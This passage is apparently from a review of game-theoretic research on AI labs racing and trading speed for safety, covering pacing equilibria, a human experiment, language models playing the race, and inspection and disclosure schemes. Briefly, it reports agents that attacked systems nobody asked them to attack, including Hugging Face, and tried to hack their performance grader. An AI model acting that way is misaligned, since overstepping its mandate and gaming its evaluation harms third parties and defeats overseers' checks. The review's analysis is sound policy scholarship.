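Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

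| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is generally more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and when all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if the next team is close behind. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

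In the model, the harmful information is about capability, so the result is not an argument against inspecting developers' safety work. Labs in an assurance game need to know how careful their rivals are. A disclosure rule could cover safety tests without revealing how close each lab is to its next model.

Enmity can matter as much as risk. The two-lab example implicitly sets enmity at 1, since a lab gets nothing if its rival succeeds. Suppose each lab valued a rival's safe success at 50, and the risk was 20% if one lab chose speed and 40% if both did. A lab facing a careful rival would expect 75 from care and 72 from speed. A lab facing a fast rival would expect 48 from care and 45 from speed. Care would therefore be the better choice whatever the rival did, with no change in the technology or the law.

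Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, took a less mathematical approach. They argued that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society but that competition pushes them away from it. They listed five factors that make cooperation more likely, which correspond to parts of the two-lab example:

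| Factor | In the two-lab example, at risks of 20% and 40% |
|---|---|
| High trust between developers | Each lab's confidence that the other will be careful |
| Large shared gains from cooperation | The 50 that each lab expects if both are careful |
| Low exposure to loss if a rival does not reciprocate | The careful lab's fall from 50 to 16 |
| Low advantage from exploiting a careful rival | The fast lab's rise from 50 to 64 |
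| Large shared losses if nobody cooperates | The fall to 30 each if both are fast |

Trust helps only after one of the other factors has made the game an assurance game. Askell and colleagues proposed joint research, outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to act that way.

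### More competitors and more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

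When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. In an account published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. On this view, an executive who warns about AI while spending billions to build it need not be a hypocrite. An executive who asks for regulation may be acting in the company's interest, because a common rule would also relieve it of pressure from its rivals.

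The number of firms also affects which policies work. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Once the market passes the critical size, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety when there are many firms but reduce it when there are few.

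Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of AI labs' haste comes from competition for the prize and how much from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

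These figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. The direction of the effect is easier to defend than its size. As the number of labs grows, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the common danger, so it races harder. If every new lab adds danger of its own, individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

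### People in a simulated race

All these models assume that decision-makers respond to payoffs in the way the equations describe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with about 340 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

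Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. In each round, Unsafe also earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. The race had a one in five chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an expected length of nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100, and tied companies split it.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A company that lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds and faced no setback.

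Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between the groups with 60% and 90% maximums, contrary to their preregistered prediction. The maximum greatly affects the expected payoff from choosing Unsafe. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe rival can expect 109 if the maximum is 10%, but only 49 at 60% and 12 at 90%. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

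The strongest of the other patterns was that players imitated their rivals. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

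The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh a disaster that would hurt both companies. The results do give some support for treating the choice of speed as a response to other people's choices, as an assurance game predicts.

### Language models in the same race

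In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race again under the same rules, with AI language models as the players. These are the average rates of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

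Models and people can choose Unsafe at similar rates for different reasons. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's previous move, the best predictor of human choices, was a poor predictor of the model's. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. This is close to the best strategy given the payoffs, and quite unlike how people played. People also differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the humans, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

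The instructions mattered more than any of this. Pham and colleagues told seven models, including five from the table, how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used such models to plan its strategy could get reckless or cautious plans by changing one sentence of the instructions.

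It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In races with three, four and five players, Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. This is weak evidence against the economic models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

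### When the word "race" creates the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race can itself create dangers, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

The two-lab example shows when this objection applies. At risks of 50% and 70%, a lab is careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above one in three. If a story lowers both labs' estimates below that level, both go fast, and each sees the other do what it feared. At risks of 20% and 40%, the story doesn't change a lab's best choice, because going fast is better for the lab whatever its rival does. The story could still do harm by increasing enmity or exaggerating the prize.

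The critics' best evidence concerns the rivalry between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies used fear of China to seek government contracts and oppose regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, and the Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the article, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

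That evidence is about governments, and a good deal of competition remains. Transformer also reports that the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The employees of American companies who signed the petition described pressure they felt at work. A lab that ignored a real rival because the word "race" is unhelpful would end up with 16, as the careful lab did.

A related objection is that winning matters less than people think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enthusiasts overestimate the benefits of racing and forget that it makes opponents more likely to race too. An article in Lawfare points out that AI products have few of the network effects that let an early leader keep its market. Askell and colleagues had earlier noted that later entrants to a market can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes.

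Small changes in this advantage can change which strategy is best. Suppose a fast lab beats a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%, and the risk is still 20% if one lab is fast and 40% if both are. Against a careful rival, care is then worth 50 and speed 48. Against a fast rival, care is worth 32 and speed 30. Care is now the dominant strategy, although the risks are the same.

### Customers who pay for safety

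Customers can also reduce the advantage of speed. Askell and colleagues describe the standard economic argument that buyers who prefer safe products and can recognise them will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them. A company that sells unsafe products also damages its reputation and risks lawsuits and tighter regulation. Under these conditions competition raises safety, because a careful company can take business from a careless one. If customers' preferences cut the fast lab's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, care would become the dominant strategy, as it did with a weaker first-mover advantage.

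But buyers can reward only the safety they can see. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers have no way to evaluate, and add that even experts struggle to explain neural networks' decisions. A business will notice if an AI system keeps deleting its files, but is much less likely to know how thoroughly the developer tested for rare, catastrophic failures.

Many of the people at risk from unsafe AI are not the developer's customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A buyer may pay extra for brakes that protect the family in the back seat, but has less reason to pay to protect strangers. If a disaster could affect everyone, nearly all the benefit of a safer model goes to people who did not choose the supplier. Competition for customers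 is therefore more likely to produce AI that works reliably for its users than AI that is safe for everybody else.

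## When rivals slow down without an outside authority

Rivals who expect to keep competing can sometimes hold each other to a careful pace without a regulator, because each can speed up if the other does. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example compete over every new generation of models, and the risk of disaster in each round is 20% if one lab is fast and 40% if both are. Each lab follows a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger: it is careful until its rival goes fast, then goes fast in every later round.

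A lab that stays careful expects 50 in every round. A lab that breaks ranks expects 64 once and 30 in each round afterwards. If a payoff in the next round is worth *δ* times the same payoff now, staying careful is at least as good when

$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 64 + \frac{30\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{14}{34} \approx 0.41$$

A lab therefore has to value the next round at least 41% as much as the present one. The threat is believable because going fast is a lab's best reply to a fast rival. This threshold assumes that a disaster destroys only one round's prize. If a disaster ended the competition permanently, a lab that sped up would also risk every later round, so a *δ* of 0.32 would be enough.

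Restraint of this kind is fragile. If labs notice a breach only after two rounds, the offender collects 64 twice, and *δ* has to be at least 0.64. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can be punished for going fast in that round, so both labs do. The threat of punishment then can't deter them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race for one decisive prize, such as AGI, comes close to having a single round. Even where the grim trigger would work, labs that expect each other to go fast will go fast themselves.

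### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins from this exchange. Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), considers slowing down without stopping. It asks when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

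Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. During a pause, existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

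A firm's profit rises at rate *α* as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's capability grows. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and nothing can go wrong. If both race, profits grow at the full rate until disaster strikes. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard *λ*, the values of pacing and racing, per unit of current profit, are

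$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

The hazard works like an extra discount on the future. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises with distance, the same inequality holds for the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

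With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05. In annual terms, profits grow by about 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing, and both firms prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 5% a year. The firms would still rather race at a constant hazard just below 5% a year, even though it produces a disaster within ten years about 39% of the time. In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about society's losses would pace more readily.

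### From a shared preference to an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal, yet each betrays the other. The two firms likewise need more than a shared preference for slowing down. They also need an arrangement in which neither firm can gain by racing while the other holds back.

A breakaway firm's gain depends on how soon its rival reacts. If the rival sees the breach at once and races too, the breakaway firm never builds a lead. Its choice is then between joint pacing and joint racing, so the 5% cutoff that determines which it prefers also determines whether it will defect. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for the grim trigger, in which a firm responds to any breach by racing forever. The result holds only if the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)*α*, because beyond that level the threat to race forever would not be believable.

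They also find a more forgiving strategy that sustains pacing from the same cutoff upwards. Firms base their decisions only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, the leader may wait for it, and then both pace together, so a firm that breaks away gains only a temporary lead.

A firm whose rival will race regardless is in a worse position. When both firms slow down, each loses *α* − *β* of profit growth for every unit of speed it gives up, because the rival's restraint gives back *β*. A firm that slows down alone loses the whole of *α*. Universal racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, the possibilities are as follows:

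| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the firms face something like an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh calculate one case in which a firm with a small lead slows to the safety threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, safety is permanent. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. That 1.5% loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

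Above 15% a year, a leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while even though its rival never slows down. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by doing the same, because the rival sets the frontier. A leading developer therefore has more power to slow development than its competitors do.

Pacing is also easier to start early. Even at high hazards, firms that have gone far enough beyond the safety threshold will race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while still in danger. Faster safety research helps because firms that pace themselves give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 2% and 6%, so a hazard of 10% a year moves from the middle range to the range where only pacing survives.

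An agreement that two firms find profitable and can enforce on each other may still endanger everyone else. In the middle range, firms that care enough about the future can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. With a discount rate of 15%, this is possible throughout the middle range of the example.

### What rivals can see of each other

All these results assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, but developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a version in which a model stays secret for a fixed time *L* and affects profits and risk only once the firm deploys it. A firm can then race unseen for time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival can never close by racing in response.

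The firms' shared preference for pacing no longer guarantees that pacing is an equilibrium. Pacing is still impossible when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag when the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 15% and the example's other values, the formula allows a lag of about one year when the hazard is 6% a year and nearly six years when it is 10%. At exactly 5%, it allows no lag, so the firms can keep nothing secret. Racing is an equilibrium outcome at every lag.

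Firms could therefore benefit from binding themselves to reveal internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's. However, the assumption that undeployed models cause no harm is questionable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

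Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, the race always ends by a definite date, when the profit from a little more progress no longer outweighs the added risk. A firm whose rival has stopped controls the danger alone, and by that date it prefers to stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first.

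If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind in the meantime and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Shorter delays rule out this equilibrium, but each firm still prefers to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh then add doubt about whether the rival is rational or a type that never stops, in a setting where each firm would stop at any point if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. At intermediate levels, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria, and better monitoring can make things worse. A firm that will quickly learn if its rival stops can wait for proof, so both wait, and the equilibrium in which they stop early disappears. Even faster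 monitoring restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can count on a prompt response.

Armstrong and colleagues were more pessimistic about information, as the previous section described, because teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what they later see. Knowing a rival's capability therefore can't deter anyone and only helps a team judge how much safety to trade for speed. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between them. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 1, chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

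The disagreement is mostly about whether developers will have time to respond to one another. If they adjust their plans repeatedly, a developer gains less from a breach that its rivals spot early. But if each is about to make one final push, learning that a rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

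Together, the models suggest that pacing itself can be dangerous. Firms that pace together end up level, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes the greatest risks when its lead is narrow. A pacing agreement that broke down late could therefore leave its members worse off than an ordinary race. An evaluator that reported only whether each firm had stayed within the limit would reveal breaches while telling rivals less about who was ahead.

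### The prize and the shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits indefinitely, so they can always threaten each other's future profits. By contrast, the three labs in Gan's model from the previous section compete for one commercial prize during the takeoff from automated machine learning engineering to superhuman science. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

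The labs hurry for two reasons. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, each lab bears only a third of the expected loss that its speed adds for the industry, because a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three (the hazard externality).

Gan measures the forces by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule, delay only postpones the payoff, and the discount rate of 0.25% a month is the whole cost. A racing lab counts a third of the hazard it would avoid, so the reduction must be three times as large to cover the same cost. The lab also needs compensation for its lower chance of winning. With *N* labs, a discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the total value at stake, and a contest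 that rewards speed at rate *κ*, the requirement is

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{discounting}} + \underbrace{(N-1)\,r}_{\text{hazard externality}} + \underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\,\pi}_{\text{contest}} \;=\; 0.25\% + 0.5\% + 7.5\%$$

The total, about 8.3% a month, is 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. Racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. The common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Progress continues even at that share because computing power doubles every six months. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, or to about 4% if every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, it could lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

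Neither force explains the race alone. Labs that faced only the hazard externality would devote 0.33% of their computing power to capability research, and labs that faced only the contest would devote 3.1%. The two multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize. The contest's share of the blame therefore depends on the order in which one imagines removing the forces:

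| Contest's share of the extra risk from racing | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The hazard externality accounts for the rest, which averages 35% in the more dangerous scenario and 56% in the less dangerous one. A policy that only made the market less winner-take-all would therefore address a larger share of the problem if AI is very dangerous than if it is moderately dangerous.

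These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's figures, and the contest has such a large effect partly because Gan fitted its strength to an assumed research share of 50%. Gan also assumed that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for a government cap on each company's risk.

The calibration also fails in some plausible cases. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose to use 50% of their computing power, yet the median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months. Short takeoffs concentrate the danger in fewer months, so a slower lab spends longer exposed to it. With a nine-month takeoff, using 50% is worse for a lab than using slightly more or slightly less, and it does better by slowing almost to a halt or racing as fast as it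 can. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs race even harder in these cases, using 95% of their computing power.

The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that an estimate assuming one should be higher. Below the 12% threshold, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs beyond the 50% share, even without a contest.

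The assumption that delay produces safety knowledge matters more than any of these numbers. If it doesn't, slowing down only lengthens the time spent with dangerous systems, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow the labs. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas there is plenty to study in current models.

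### One lab's restraint

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint achieves a similar fraction. If a lab cuts its share to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that a common rule at 10% would.

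That is a substantial benefit from one company out of three, but the company itself is worse off. By Gan's formula, its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even after accounting for the lower risk of catastrophe. The rivals' response isn't guaranteed either. When the prize is small compared with the value that every surviving lab keeps, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

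Gan concludes that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to adopt the safer pace, because each would gain by breaking it. This follows from the model's design, in which labs choose only once and so cannot punish a breach by racing later. That rules out the threats that support pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's work. Gan lists dynamic strategies and observable leads among the things that could change his results. A pledge is more likely to hold if labs can see one another's progress and expect several more rounds of competition than if they think the next breakthrough will decide the competition.

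Open publication could remove both forces without any threat. In an idealised version, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all work from the same frontier. The contest ends because no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also changes the arrival date and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab gives the two the same relative weight as they would have under a common rule. In Gan's calibration, the labs slow to the same average of 0.06%.

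Publishing research gives rivals the lead itself, whereas the monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh recommend only lets them see it. Publishing is also further from current practice than monitoring is. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and holding research back restores the reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the lab publishes. The danger in Gan's model is AI that escapes its developers' control, so the model leaves out the harm people might do with published methods.

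### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a company can make its rivals safer by competing with them. In the September 2026 essay, he says Anthropic aims to get AI companies to compete on safety, and calls the result a "race to the top". In this race, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, benefits from it, and so gives other companies a reason to copy it. He denies that the idea is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

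Amodei describes several ways rivals could come to slow down without an outside authority. Skilled people may prefer to work for a responsible developer, and customers and the media may reward it too. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. These pressures also work faster than legislation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, because they act so slowly.

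In the two-lab example with risks of 20% and 40%, the argument works if talent, sales and good publicity are together worth more than the 14 that a lab gains by going fast. The lab would then be careful whatever its rival did. Shared safety research is another way to get rivals to slow down, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model it would make the threshold rise faster and so make pacing easier to sustain.

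Gan's model is less encouraging about shared research. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% if labs don't change their speed. But racing labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Getting every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe further, to 54%, but the labs still race. On these figures, a race to the top in safety work helps, but far less than a limit on speed.

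The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can settle into advancing only as fast as safety does, which leaves no danger, while Gan's labs always face some. Better safety research reduces the danger that Gan's labs could remove by delaying, so they have less reason to slow down.

Amodei's evidence comes mainly from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, and he is in a position to see this happen, but he has an interest in its being true and does not name the practices or the companies. Candidates give up a job when they decline an offer, so an employer can learn something from that choice. Their stated reason is less informative because they give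 up nothing by offering it, particularly when the new employer has asked them to. Interest in a practice is also weaker evidence than adoption, and rivals that adopted one may have had other reasons. A better test would use dated records of when each company introduced particular practices and what its recruits and customers said beforehand.

Anthropic's commercial success can support either side. According to Karpf, the company is winning the AI race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has told investors its potential market is $30 trillion. That suggests a reputation for caution need not ruin a developer, but it also means that the developer that says the most about racing is setting the pace. Amodei acknowledges that a leader can do more to pull others upwards but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead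 to act on its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite mistakes.

That strategy has limits, because competition over safety has not stopped companies from competing on speed. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. This does not prove that Anthropic's example had no effect, since nobody can observe how the same years would have gone without the company.

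Rewards for safety probably work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cause little delay. A job candidate can learn whether a company admits outside evaluators, but a candidate who wants to work on the most capable models may be less attracted to a company that will build them two years later. Amodei's plan makes a similar distinction. Anthropic committed by itself to embedded evaluators and hopes governments will require other companies to match it, but he says limits on the rate of progress need coordination among companies, some of it with government support.

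## Getting developers to disclose risks and keep promises

A limit on development speed is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether developers are keeping to it. Developers hold most of the evidence, and they can mislead outsiders by withholding private information, such as a bad test result or their own estimate of the chance that a model will cause a disaster. They can also take hidden actions, such as cutting a testing programme short. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a developer rewarded for honest reports can still test very little, and one whose test records are checked can still hide what its staff believe.

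A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how a public disclosure can leave out private information. In it, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above two was plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted the company's uncertainty.

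### Penalties and inspections

Suppose the two labs in the earlier example, at risks of 20% and 40%, have agreed to be careful, and one of them keeps its word. The other can raise its payoff from 50 to 64 by secretly going fast. An inspector catches a cheating lab with probability *p* and wrongly penalises an honest one with probability *f*. If the penalty is *F*, honesty is worth 50 − *fF* and cheating is worth 64 − *pF*. The lab therefore complies when

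$$(p-f)\,F \ge 14$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.02, the penalty must be at least 50, which is everything an honest lab expects to earn.

The lab must also want to join. If the agreement collapses without it, both labs go fast and each expects 30, so the lab joins when 50 − *fF* ≥ 30. These are the results for inspectors of different quality:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of penalising an honest lab | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Honest lab's payoff at that penalty |
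|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 24 | 49.5 |
| 30% | 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 30% | 10% | 70 | 43 |
| 30% | 20% | 140 | 22 |

In the last case, no penalty works, because one large enough to deter cheating leaves an honest lab with less than the 30 it expects outside the agreement. A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if *p* is at least 1.7 times *f*.

Better detection helps with both conditions because it lowers the penalty needed for deterrence, which in turn lowers the expected penalty honest labs face from false accusations. Raising the penalty helps only with deterrence. If an inspector wrongly accuses one honest lab in ten, any penalty above 200 drives honest labs away.

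The figure of 30 also depends on what happens when a lab refuses to join. If the agreement still bound its rival, that lab could go fast and expect 64, and no penalty on members would persuade it to sign.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capability implies that inspectors must see internal progress as well as released products. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar point about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

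### Why silence can be informative

Developers sometimes disclose private information even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if a seller can prove its claims, buyers can treat silence as bad news. If four developers privately put the risk from their models at 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and all stay silent, outsiders assume the average of 2.5%, so the developers at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Outsiders then assume that the silent developers average 3.5%, so the one at 3% publishes too. Outsiders can then infer that the last silent developer is the one at 4%.

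The argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer has anything to disclose. A developer that found a serious danger can then look the same as one that never tested for it, and a developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Rules that require developers to publish test results therefore work best when they also require developers to run the tests.

It also fails if outsiders can't check a claim. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks this is the case now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She argues that outside investigators should therefore spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence, and publish as much of it as they can.

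### Licences that unsafe providers would refuse

A regulator could also write rules under which unsafe providers prefer to stay out of the market. Singh and colleagues work out when this is possible. In their setting, the provider knows how its model performs in general, but the regulator can't look inside the model and sees only evidence such as its errors on a sample of test cases. A bad model may do well on that sample by chance.

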